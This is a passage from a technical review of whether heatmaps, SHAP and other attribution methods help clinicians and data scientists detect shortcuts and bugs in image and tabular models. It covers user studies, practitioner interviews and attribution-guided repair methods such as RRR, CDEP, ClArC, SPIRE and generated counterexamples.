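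With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, so the best estimate is that the heatmaps prevented about a fifth of the loss those models caused. But the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to +7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have done slight harm, made no difference, or prevented almost two thirds of the loss.

Any clinician who recognised the problem could have ignored the model and relied on their own judgement, which was right 73% of the time. On average, clinicians didn't do this. Jabbour attributes this to clinicians having to understand both what a heatmap is communicating and the explanation itself. Some clinicians may have noticed the bright bones but dismissed them as a flaw in the picture. The trial's main outcome, diagnostic accuracy, doesn't distinguish clinicians who missed the warning from those who saw it but still followed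 the prediction.

### Faces, house prices and new images

Three other studies are often cited as evidence that explanations don't help people find errors, though each tested something different:

- Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) gave people LRP heatmaps of an image classifier. As Adebayo and colleagues summarise the results, the heatmaps improved people's understanding of the classifier but were of limited use for predicting its answers to new images.
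- Chu and colleagues (2020) asked people to estimate the age of faces with a model's help. Heatmaps did not make the estimates more accurate. Müller suggests that people already knew where to look, but not how to convert wrinkles into a number of years.
- Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) used a linear model of house prices. According to Adebayo and colleagues, people struggled to find its errors even when they could see its coefficients.

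The house-price study is especially relevant to the audits of tabular models because it used a linear model, which its coefficients describe exactly, so inaccurate attributions can't be why people missed the errors. The face study provides much less evidence about detecting bugs, since its participants had to judge ages rather than the model.

### Reviews from 2024 to 2026

Müller's review sorts the studies by task, which helps explain the mixed results. The evidence that heatmaps help was most consistent when people had to find bugs or biases. Heatmaps rarely helped people classify images, and medical experts usually did no better with them. In tasks about the model, heatmaps helped mostly when its prediction was wrong, whereas in tasks about the image they helped only when the prediction was right.

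In a 2018 bug-finding experiment, heatmaps sometimes left people unable to tell whether a model had used the content of a picture or a caption printed on it. Achtibat and colleagues (2023) found that heatmaps helped people recognise when a model relied on an artifact but helped less when it did not, a weakness similar to the false alarms in the computed tests.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, drawn from a search of five databases up to November 2025. Attributions were often associated with better opinions of the system, but their effects on clinicians' decisions and on automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice too readily, were less clear. Explanations that show similar cases or named concepts had more support, and several studies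 reported improvements in both opinions and objective measures.

Ud Din and colleagues call this evidence methodologically fragile. They rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, however well designed. The review also covers explanations in general, so a favourable study in it may not have included a defective model. Higher trust without better decisions could even be a disadvantage for a hospital worried that a model relies on shortcuts.

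### Were the heatmaps at fault?

Poor heatmaps could explain some of the failures. In the computed tests on dog photos, SmoothGrad marked a planted tag almost as strongly for models that ignored it as for models that relied on it. If participants in the 2022 study saw similar heatmaps, even a careful tester would have had little evidence for identifying a defective model.

The choice of method also mattered in the husky experiment by Colin and colleagues, where Grad-CAM helped much more than the plain gradient method. Colin and colleagues also found that none of the usual computed measures of faithfulness predicted which heatmaps would help people, so developers can't easily choose the best method in advance. Across the studies in Müller's review, properties of the explanation had surprisingly little influence on the results.

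Poor heatmaps are a weaker explanation for the other failures. In the 2020 study, most participants noticed that the spurious model's heatmaps marked the wrong place. In the hospital trial, the heatmaps marked bones, which were a real clue to the patient's age.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, designed misleading explanations of a problematic model and showed in a study with domain experts that such explanations could manipulate people into trusting the model. This is a risk when a seller supplies both the model and the explanations.

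### Did people need training or a warning?

Crowd workers in the larger husky experiment learned to predict a biased classifier, so a lack of machine learning knowledge is not enough to explain the failures. These workers practiced repeatedly with the same model, which the testers and clinicians may not have done. Among workers who saw gradient heatmaps, accuracy rose from 53.9% in the first session to 73.3% in the third, compared with 55.7% to 62.9% among those who did not. Clinicians in the hospital trial saw only three predictions from biased models.

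Practice may matter less when a heatmap is easy to read. The Grad-CAM group already scored 77.6% in the first session, perhaps because Grad-CAM highlights one broad patch instead of many scattered pixels.

The 2022 study tested whether people fail to notice a model's defects because they don't suspect any. With SmoothGrad, the median rating of the spurious model was 3 whether or not participants were warned. With TCAV, a warning lowered the median from 3 to 2. TCAV scores named concepts, so a warned participant can look up the suspicious one, which a heatmap doesn't allow.

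Suspicion may have played a larger role in the original husky study, because the participants knew about spurious correlations from their courses and the researchers asked them directly how the classifier told the animals apart. A tester who only has to approve or reject a model may never ask how it tells classes apart.

### Did people have the wrong task?

The task explains more of the pattern than any of the other three factors. Colin and colleagues used the same heatmap methods for all three tasks. Besides the task with huskies and wolves, participants predicted how one classifier would distinguish two similar kinds of leaf, and how another would label ImageNet photos, half of which it got wrong. The table shows the utility of each kind of heatmap.

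| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Similar leaves | ImageNet mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Uninformative map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

No method helped with the ImageNet mistakes, and Grad-CAM, which had the best result on huskies, had the worst on ImageNet. Müller gives the example of a model that often confuses two similar species of fox. Its heatmaps look almost identical whether the answer is right or wrong, so they can't show people why it makes mistakes. In the husky task, the classifier relied on the background instead of the animal, which a heatmap can show directly.

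This fits the 2020 study too, because a spurious background shows up in a heatmap and a mislabelled training image does not.

The hospital trial fits this pattern less well. The biased model relied on the wrong part of the image, which is the kind of error that heatmaps should reveal best. But the clinicians were diagnosing patients, and they saw the heatmap alongside a prediction that seemed to offer an answer. Researchers could separate judging the model from diagnosing patients by showing the same heatmaps to two groups of clinicians and asking only one group to decide whether the model is fit for use before making any diagnoses. If that group rejected the biased model, hospitals would have a reason to review heatmaps before adopting a model instead of relying on doctors to catch its errors during diagnosis.

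## Interviews and surveys of practitioners

Researchers have interviewed and surveyed practitioners, and watched them work, to study how they decide whether to compute attributions, which method to trust and when to stop looking. In experiments, by contrast, researchers choose the model, the attribution method and the question.

### Who uses attributions at work

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The rest worked at companies, universities and non-profits, most of which belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI.

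Attributions were the most common kind of explanation in use, and Shapley values, which SHAP is based on, were the most common kind of attribution. The main users were the engineers who built the models, not the people affected by them. Engineers used attributions for debugging and as a sanity check before release.

One company in the study explains credit models for banks. Before a model's launch, the banks' risk analysts review its Shapley values to check that it uses the features a person would use. This review could catch a model that relies on an account number, but probably not one that relies on a sensible column with corrupted values.

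Bhatt and colleagues list eight deployments, six of which used attributions. The organisations compared explanations mostly by mathematical properties, such as whether the scores add up to the model's output. The listed criteria did not include whether an explanation had exposed a known defect.

### Planted problems in census data

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether data scientists notice the kinds of problems they meet at work. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems, then built similar problems into data from the 1994 US census. Eleven people at a large technology company used a notebook to explore the data and a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Six of them had the curves of an additive model, and five had SHAP plots of a tree model.

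The researchers asked a question about each problem. They gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or for a request for more tests.

| Problem | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|
| An age of 38 (the average) replaces the real age of 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Three different names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Two education columns with the same information | 3 of 11 |
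| Arbitrary bands for working hours | 3 of 11 |
| A model from 1994 data may not work today | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty errors are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

Participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems on average, but this overstates how much the plots helped, because a data scientist could recognise the last two problems without a plot. The other four each involved something wrong with a column. The 11 participants had 44 chances in total to notice these four, and did so 11 times (25%), even though the questions named the columns. Every participant used a tool, so the study can't show whether the tools improved this rate.

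The age problem imitates a common way to fill in missing values. Suppose 2,400 of the 10,000 people in the data are high earners, and 250 people are 38, of whom 80 are high earners. Changing the age of 240 random high earners to 38 adds about 232 people to that age, because about 8 were already 38. The share of high earners at 38 rises from 32% (80 of 250) to about 65% (312 of 482). The age column now leaks part of the outcome, and an accurate plot of the model has a spike at 38.

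### Stopping at a plausible picture

One participant didn't know the reason for the spike but decided it made sense because the plot showed it so clearly. Another compared average ages in the data, found the same pattern as in the SHAP plot and gave the highest confidence rating. This check could not expose the error, because the averages came from the same corrupted column. An intervention check would also have matched the plot, since the model does use the age of 38. Counting the people of each age would have been more useful, because it would have shown far too many 38-year-olds.

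Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. Each person saw plots from one of the two tools. For about half of them, the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important.

People who saw the rearranged names had less confidence that the model was reasonable. But they were not significantly more likely to mention a suspicion, and they rated the model about as ready for deployment as other participants did. Across all groups, about two thirds of participants leaned towards deploying the model.

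Many of the practitioners could not read the plots. Only 5.6% accurately described the score axis in the plot for a single prediction, and only 1.9% did so for each of the other two kinds of plot. About half did not understand the axis at all, although everyone had access to a tutorial. The additive model's curves were easier to read than the SHAP plots.

In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), most of the ten practitioners used a different explanation tool successfully despite struggling with background concepts such as prior class probabilities. The paper argues that every such tool should include a well-designed tutorial, but the survey by Kaur and colleagues suggests that a tutorial is not enough.

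### Reading importance as causation

One survey participant saw a plot of how the model's output varied with marital status, and thought the model was right to rate widowed people as more likely to have a high income because they are more likely to inherit assets. The plot contained nothing about inheritance, and the pattern could reflect age, errors in the data or many other things.

Such a story might be true, but it can lead people to stop investigating too early. A doctor who interpreted the pneumonia model in the same way might have concluded that asthma protects patients, when in fact intensive care had lowered the risk for patients with asthma.

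Many organisations told Bhatt and colleagues that they would like causal explanations, and one chief scientist called causal factors "the holy grail of explainability". But the methods these organisations had could not provide such explanations.

### Choosing the method whose output looks right

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies, all of whom used attributions at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

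The interviewees mostly looked at the five to ten features with the highest scores. Krishna and colleagues therefore measure agreement between explanations A and B as

feature agreement = (number of features in the top k of both A and B) / k.

If one method's top three features are age, prior offences and sex, and another's are prior offences, age and length of stay in jail, their agreement is 2/3. This measure ignores the order of the features and whether each raises or lowers the output, so the researchers use other measures to compare those.

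They also showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, 13 from academia and 12 from industry. The explanations concerned a neural network that predicted whether defendants had a low or high score on COMPAS, a rating of their risk of reoffending. When participants thought that two explanations disagreed, they said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient × input in only 7.0%. Their reasons included:

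- the method's theory or publication date (33%)
- a better match with their intuition (32%)
- a belief that LIME and SHAP are better for tables (23%)

Relying on intuition is especially risky when looking for bugs, because a correct explanation of a defective model should look wrong. Suppose a credit model relies on customers' ID numbers. One method gives the ID number the highest score, while another gives the highest scores to income and debt. A developer who picks the explanation that looks more sensible will reject the one that reveals the bug.

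One participant reacted better to an odd gradient × input explanation that gave high scores only to age and race. The participant suggested that this could be a sign of bias in the data. Changing those columns and measuring the output would show whether the network relied on them.

The company that explains credit models had also found that LIME's explanations didn't match human intuition. Bhatt and colleagues point to research showing that LIME's results can vary with the randomly altered copies of an input it uses, so the company may have been right to distrust them. Intuition alone can't distinguish an unstable explanation from an accurate explanation of a strange model, but running LIME again with new random copies would directly test whether its explanations are stable.

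Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses about everyday work described either an arbitrary rule for resolving disagreements between explanations or no way to resolve them. The figure comes from only 14 people, of whom seven had personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five had no solution, and two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that attribution methods agree more. This would make choosing a method easier, but agreement doesn't prove that the methods are right. In the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, all five methods gave extra attribution to a harmless watermark.

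### Inspecting a handful of images

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, watched 18 practitioners debug a classifier for ten bird species. The researchers had planted several shortcuts. For example, every training photo of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus. The model also learned to recognise hooded mergansers by water. Some test photos of woodpeckers had no cactus, which caused visible errors. The test photos of mergansers resembled the training photos, so relying on water caused no visible errors.

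Participants had an hour with an interface that combined SmoothGrad heatmaps, lists of the features the model used, and a table of its errors. They found an average of 3.5 bugs, and the most successful found seven. These results are hard to compare with how many bugs practitioners find at work, because the researchers discussed four specific failures with participants after letting them explore freely. The paper's charts also exclude three experienced participants who found fewer than two bugs, and the average may too.

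Participants usually started from the model's errors, so they often overlooked shortcuts that still gave correct answers. They rarely considered that a correct answer might come from a shortcut until the researchers prompted them, though a few found such shortcuts while investigating something else.

Some participants formed a theory from very few images, didn't check it on others and proposed the wrong fix. One participant decided early that the model relied too much on colour and looked for confirmation in photos of other species, but did not work out which colours caused the problem or search for other bugs.

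Inspecting more heatmaps isn't always practical. In the study by Bhatt and colleagues, engineers at one company used heatmaps to check a model that detects drivers' smiles. The heatmaps worked for single videos and tiny datasets, but the engineers couldn't combine those of 100 million frames, because a driver's mouth isn't always at the same pixels. The company considered grouping similar heatmaps, much as SpRAy does, but a person would still have to label each group.

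### When attributions led to a useful question

The four people who questioned the spike at age 38 had caught a real preprocessing error. Some survey participants also noticed the spike. One of them, with only two months of machine learning experience, worried that it described a very specific group of people. Another participant, with four years of experience, saw no warning signs in plots whose feature names had been rearranged.

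In the bird study, five participants scanned the list of features for the whole model and quickly questioned "cactus" and "water". Such a list covers many images and names each feature, which makes irrelevant features easier to recognise. But producing it takes considerable work, because crowd workers first have to describe what the heatmaps highlight.

Three other participants in that study blamed how the images were prepared, saying, for example, that the resolution was too low to show the differences between similar species. This diagnosis is plausible, but nobody retrained the model to test it.

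The smile-detection company discovered that its separate detector for raised cheeks was relying on the mouth. People usually raise their cheeks when they smile, so the mouth worked as a shortcut. The engineers accepted this reliance in the smile detector but not in the cheek detector.

Attributions can also give engineers something specific to discuss with a domain expert. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations used them to find where a model's behaviour differed from what experts expected. Some practitioners told Balayn and colleagues that they wanted explanations in words, partly so that experts could comment on the features. An expert can judge whether a model should use a feature, such as a cactus to identify a woodpecker, but engineers have to test whether it does. Many organisations instead treated the expert's judgement as the standard for a correct explanation, which could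 lead them to reject an accurate explanation of a bad model.

*Faulty or Ready?* (2023), a follow-up study by Balayn's group, recommends specialised training for practitioners.

### Small samples and self-report

With samples this small, the percentages are very imprecise. Krishna and colleagues found that 21 of 25 data scientists (84%) had often seen methods disagree, with a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 95%. The 86% figure comes from 12 of 14 people, and its interval is about 57% to 98%. Both intervals are calculated as if the samples were random, but many participants in these studies came from the researchers' networks, company mailing lists or social media.

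Self-reports also leave out whatever people failed to notice. In the second study by Krishna and colleagues, five of 19 people said they did not encounter disagreements at work, but three of them had not really paid attention to the issue. For the same reason, interviewees can describe a bug that an attribution revealed but not one that everybody missed.

Watching people work avoids errors of memory, but the census and bird studies gave participants unfamiliar data and limited time. In their own jobs, participants might know that an age of 38 means "missing", or have a colleague who does. They might also be busier and look less carefully at the age column, since nobody has asked them about it.

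### Practice in 2026

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed similar habits in *From Curiosity to Caution*, a study of 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists using SHAP to explore data about the Titanic's passengers. Novices relied heavily on the plots and made up stories to explain them. One suggested that older passengers had died more often because they didn't make it onto the lifeboats. Experts were more sceptical, and often ignored SHAP and relied on their own code.

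The novices answered 81% of ten questions about the data and model correctly, compared with 74% for the experts. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. All the participants, including the experts, were between 21 and 30, so the results may not apply to senior engineers.

The study can't establish whether practice has improved since 2020, because its participants, data and task were different. Repeating the census survey with a comparable group would be a better test, but recruiting that group could be harder now. Naqvi and colleagues discarded their first round of participants because most knew less than their test scores suggested and were using generative AI during the sessions. Almost everyone in that round had also rated their AI skills highly, which is another reason to be cautious about self-reports.

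Experience seems to reduce misplaced trust, but it doesn't ensure that people interpret warnings correctly. In the 2020 survey, people with more machine learning experience were less willing to deploy the model. In the 2026 study, several experts saw signs of bias in the SHAP plots and took this as evidence against SHAP. Only two experts recognised that the problem was in the data or the model and that SHAP had helped reveal it.

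## Repairs guided by attributions, and comparisons with other tests

A repair can test whether an attribution was right. If a heatmap marks the feature that a model relies on, making the model ignore that feature should improve its results on images where the feature is absent or no longer correlates with the label. If the results don't improve, the model may never have used the feature, the repair may have failed, or the model may have switched to another shortcut. An improvement isn't conclusive either, because extra training can help for unrelated reasons.

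### Penalising attribution on a marked region

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a repair known as RRR, which adds a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce:

total error = prediction error + λ · (sum of gᵢ² over the marked pixels).

It works as follows:

1. A person or a program marks the irrelevant region of each training image.
2. For each marked pixel i, the software computes gᵢ, the rate at which the sum of the log probabilities of all the classes would change if that pixel changed.
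3. It squares these gradients, adds them up and multiplies the sum by λ, which sets the strength of the penalty.
4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total error.

Suppose a model has a prediction error of 0.3 and its squared gradients on a hospital tag add up to 0.05. With λ = 10, its total error is 0.3 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.8. A model that ignores the tag has no penalty, so if its prediction error is 0.4, its total error is also 0.4. Training therefore favours the second model, even though it is less accurate on the training data.

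Ross and colleagues report much better generalisation when conditions differ between training and test. But the flat function of Sundararajan and colleagues shows that a model can have a small gradient for a feature and still use it, so a model could satisfy the penalty and continue to rely on the tag. Anders and colleagues warn more generally that a penalty on attributions can't guarantee a repair, because researchers have manipulated models so that their attributions change almost arbitrarily while their predictions stay the same.

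### Coloured patches on skin images

CDEP, the method in *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019), penalises a different attribution. It splits the score for a class into β, the part that comes from a chosen region, and γ, the rest. It then penalises the distance between β and a target, which is zero for an irrelevant region. CDEP needs much less memory than penalising gradients.

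They tested it on 21,654 skin images from the ISIC collection. Colourful patches appeared in about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. A program divided each image into segments and marked those whose colour differed greatly from that of typical Caucasian skin. The researchers then trained the last layers of a network to classify the images without using the patches.

| Training | AUC on images without patches | AUC on all test images |
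|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, without the patch images | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| RRR | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.94 |

CDEP's gain is consistent with the patches having been a shortcut, but it is small. Discarding the patch images achieved half of that gain on the images without patches. The RRR result is weak evidence against that method because memory limits forced the researchers to use small batches and try few settings.

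The test also leaves out the most dangerous case, a malignant lesion next to a patch, because the collection had no such images. A network that treats patches as evidence of a benign lesion would probably make its worst mistakes on such images.

CDEP can also address a shortcut that has no fixed location in the image. Rieger and colleagues trained a network to recognise digits by shape instead of colour by penalising the contribution of each individual pixel, so that the network had to rely on combinations of pixels. No one has to mark image regions for this, but the developer must already suspect that the network relies on colour.

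### Removing an artifact's direction

Anders and colleagues, who had found their ImageNet artifacts with SpRAy, remove them from the network's internal representation:

1. Collect images with the artifact and similar images without it.
2. Run both groups through the network and record the output of one layer, which is a list of numbers h for each image.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. Its weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction v that represents the artifact.
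4. Remove the artifact's signal along v.

They offer two ways to carry out the last step. P-ClArC inserts a correction into the network and needs almost no training. Such a correction can be written as

h′ = h − (h · v − m)v,

where m is the average of h · v for images without the artifact. For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8), h = (3, 4) and m = 1. Then h · v = 5, and subtracting 4v gives h′ = (0.6, 0.8). The new value along v is 1, as in an ordinary image. A-ClArC instead adds the artifact to training images of every class and continues training, so that the artifact no longer helps to predict the label.

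Either way, the developer needs a good set of comparison images. If all the images with patches are benign and all those without are malignant, v will partly represent "benign", and removing v will also remove useful information.

In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) tested P-ClArC on photos of faces with a copyright tag whose visibility was correlated with smiling. They averaged accuracy over four groups (smiling or not, with or without the tag). The ordinary network scored 51.3%, close to chance, and P-ClArC raised this to 65.9%. RR-ClArC, a later version that uses a penalty, reached 68.7%. Both repairs had perfect labels for the tag, so these results measure how well a repair works after someone has found the shortcut.

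### When the maps improve but the results don't

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested whether correcting a model's heatmaps also improves its performance on new data. In a simple artificial task, it did. The networks had to tell whether an image contained one cross or two, and a box in the corner indicated the right answer in training but the wrong one in the test. An ordinary network had a test AUC of 0. The repairs that moved the attribution away from the box also greatly improved the AUC.

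The results were different for two X-ray tasks. For enlarged hearts, 90% of the positive training images came from one hospital collection, and the test reversed this link. The repaired networks were supposed to ignore the edges of the X-rays, which were covered by a circular mask. For pneumonia, the shortcut was the direction of the X-ray beam, and the networks were supposed to use only the areas that experts had marked as diseased.

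The researchers compared several repairs:

- Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the relevant area.
- ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal responses to an image and to its shuffled copy.
- An adversarial method trains a second network to distinguish these responses, and the main network to prevent it.
- GradMask and RRR penalise gradients outside the relevant area.

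The table shows averages over ten training runs. Overlap compares the relevant area with the pixels that integrated gradients scores highest, and is calculated as in the backdoor tests by Lin and colleagues.

| Training | Enlarged heart: AUC | Enlarged heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
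| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

ActDiff greatly improved the heatmaps for enlarged hearts, but the AUC rose by only 0.03. An ordinary network reached an AUC of 0.93 when the hospital was not linked to the disease, so most of the problem remained. For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, but the already poor overlap became worse.

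A likely explanation is that a mask blocks only shortcuts outside the relevant area. The hospital and the direction of the beam affect the whole X-ray, including the heart and lungs. Zech and colleagues had found that most parts of an X-ray are enough to identify the hospital. A repaired network can therefore still identify the hospital from the heart. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and acknowledge that they used small samples and extreme differences between training and test data.

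They doubt that heatmaps are useful for diagnosing such failures. Their results more strongly support a narrower conclusion, that a better heatmap doesn't prove a repair succeeded. The ordinary networks' heatmaps did show some sign of the problem, but only when compared with heatmaps from networks trained without the shortcut. For enlarged hearts, the overlap was 0.33 when the hospital was a shortcut and 0.42 when it wasn't. For pneumonia, it was 0.05 and 0.10.

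### Choosing which layer to edit

The 2026 rectification method by Yang and colleagues uses attributions to choose which layer of a network to repair. It needs at least one corrupted image and its clean copy. For each layer, the method computes attribution scores that add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the two images. Because this total is the same for every layer, the researchers can compare layers. They edit the layer where, judging by the attributions, a small edit would reduce the difference most.

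The edit changes the layer's weights W to

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ,

where k is the layer's input for the corrupted image, C summarises its inputs across the training data, and Λ is chosen to give the output of the clean image. In the horse example, the weights for horse evidence and the tag are 1 and 3. The tagged photo of the indistinct horse has k = (0.5, 1), which gives 3.5 instead of the 0.5 it would give without the tag. If C is 100 for horse evidence, 1 for the tag and 0 elsewhere, the new weights are about 0.985 and 0.007. The photo now gives 0.5, and the weight for horse evidence has barely changed.

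Yang and colleagues report that a single clean copy can be enough for the repair. They tested the method on backdoors, spurious correlations and the ISIC skin images. A successful repair would support the choice of layer, but it would be little evidence that attributions can discover artifacts, because the artifact must already be known.

### Requirements of the alternatives

Researchers could compare detection methods directly by planting several shortcuts, applying each method without revealing them, and counting the hits and false alarms. The studies below mostly compare repairs or test only one method.

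| Test | What it requires | Main cost | What it can miss | Comparison with attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another site | labelled images from that site | collecting the data | shortcuts that work at both sites | no count of hits and misses |
| Error rates by subgroup | a suspected feature and labels for it | labelling, and finding enough unusual cases | features without labels | repairs only |
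| Removing or adding objects | outlines of the objects | drawing the outlines | blur, texture and objects without outlines | one example photo, and repairs |
| Edited X-rays | a list of findings and an image generator | checks by radiologists | scanner settings and findings not on the list | none |
| Generated counterexamples | a generator, and a teacher who knows the task | training the generator and reviewing images | changes the generator can't make | repairs only |
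| Removing image tokens | a box around each object | 197 runs of the model per image | cues inside the box or spread over many tokens | none with known shortcuts |

Testing a model at another site can reveal a problem without identifying its cause, so it works best together with heatmaps, as in the COVID-19 study by DeGrave and colleagues.

### Comparing subgroups and removing objects

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) examined a model trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photos with outlined objects. The model detected 86.6% of tennis rackets in photos with people but 41.2% in photos without them. This gap suggests that the model relied on people to detect rackets, although photos without people could also be harder for other reasons.

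Subgroup comparisons become imprecise when few examples break the pattern. If 40 of 1,000 images break it and are split evenly between two classes, each unusual group has 20 images. An accuracy of 80% in such a group has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. A second shortcut would divide the groups further.

Labels for the shortcut also help with repair. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, got the best results by both repeating the rarer combinations of disease and shortcut in training and separating information about the two inside the network. They did not test attribution-based repairs, so their ranking doesn't show whether such repairs would do better.

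SPIRE, a method by Plumb and colleagues, tests more directly whether a model relies on a suspected object. It covers that object in photos that also contain the object the model should detect, and counts how often the prediction changes. Covering the people changed the model's prediction about a tennis racket 63% of the time. In one photo, the saliency map seemed to show that the person didn't affect the model's prediction, but the model failed to detect the racket once the person was removed. It also reported a racket when the researchers removed the racket and left the person. The saliency map clearly failed to reveal the model's reliance on the person, but one photo isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

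SPIRE checked about 2,700 pairs of objects in COCO and found 29 where removing one object changed the prediction for the other at least 40% of the time. Some of these pairs would have been hard to guess from the data. For example, the model used people to detect toothbrushes, even though people were no more common in photos with toothbrushes than in other photos. It also treated the presence of a cat as evidence that there was no tie. However, covering a person can also hide part of another object, such as a racket, so a changed prediction may not always mean that the model relied on the person.

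SPIRE repairs a model by adding edited photos to the training data to weaken the link between objects, such as rackets and people. If 90 photos contain both a racket and a person, 90 contain neither, 10 contain only a racket, and 10 contain only a person, SPIRE can add enough edited photos to bring each group to 90. It is also designed to balance the edits between photos with and without rackets, because otherwise the model could use the grey boxes that hide objects as a new shortcut.

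In controlled tests with eight pairs of objects, SPIRE repaired models better than RRR and CDEP. On the full COCO data, the improvement was modest. Average precision on balanced data rose from 46.2% to 47.3%, while on the original data it fell from 64.1% to 63.7%. On the ISIC skin images, balanced average precision rose from 71.0% to 76.4%. Too few malignant images had patches, so the researchers had to include edited ones in this test. Including them covers the dangerous case that the CDEP test left out, but the edits may have influenced the result.

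### Edited X-rays

Cooke, Jung and colleagues (*RoentMod*, 2025) tested whether chest X-ray models use one disease as a shortcut for another. They used an image generator to add a finding, such as a lung mass, to a real X-ray while trying to preserve the rest of the image. Each edit takes less than two seconds on a consumer graphics card.

Two radiology readers judged 93% of 800 edited X-rays realistic. For six conditions, the requested finding appeared in 89% to 99% of the images. The researchers dropped two other conditions that the generator added less reliably. The readers saw no real X-rays for comparison, so the 93% figure may be too high.

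In all four models tested, adding one finding changed the predictions for the others. In Ark+, a large model, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentile points. Some of these changes may be correct, because the generator often adds findings that weren't requested. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the edits that requested fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of the edits for most other conditions.

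Training on edited and real X-rays together improved the AUC by 3% to 19% in internal tests, and by 1% to 11% for five of the six conditions in external tests. The external gains are the better evidence that the repair removed something harmful. But each edited X-ray was requested with only one finding, and the new model tended to underestimate a disease when another was present, so the repair had introduced a weaker shortcut in the opposite direction.

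### Generated counterexamples

SPIRE and RoentMod need a list of objects or findings to change, and UNMASK needs a language model to propose cues. Bender and colleagues let the generator find the change, much as trigger synthesis does for backdoors:

1. The generator alters an image until the classifier gives a different answer.
2. A teacher compares the two images and decides whether the relevant feature has changed.
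3. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The classifier trains again, and the process repeats.

For example, the generator may change an image of a blond woman into one of a blond man so that the classifier outputs "not blond". The hair is still blond, so the teacher rejects the new label and the classifier gets a counterexample.

The table compares this method with RR-ClArC and with DFR, which retrains the network's last layer with more weight on rare groups. The figures are average accuracy over the four groups.

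| Task | Shortcut | Ordinary | DFR | RR-ClArC | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | background | 51.1% | 52.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | copyright tag | 51.3% | 53.0% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | sex | 72.7% | 77.5% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue | hospital | 55.3% | 71.9% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Type of ovarian follicle | size | 65.9% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

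The follicle task shows how this method could help where heatmaps don't. Follicles hold developing egg cells, and growing follicles are usually larger than early ones, but the correct way to distinguish them is by their layers of cells. Size alone gives the right answer for 82% of the 1,507 images. An altered image in which only the follicle's size has changed can show whether the classifier uses its size or its cells, which a heatmap that marks the follicle can't show.

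The teacher in most experiments was another model, trained on data without the artificial correlation. A developer who already had such a model would have little need for the repair. A human teacher also improved the classifier, but only in a test with the simple squares. Random feedback reduced accuracy to chance, which is good evidence that the teacher's knowledge mattered and not just the extra images. The method depends heavily on the generator. On the tissue images, accuracy with three other generators was 48% to 55%, no better than the ordinary network.

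### Removing image tokens

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, developed a method for vision transformers, a newer kind of image model. These models divide an image into small squares called tokens, here 196, and can process the image with some tokens missing. The researchers remove one token at a time and record how much the model's confidence in the correct class falls. This gives an attribution without filling the gap with grey or black, which could itself affect the prediction.

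They then calculate

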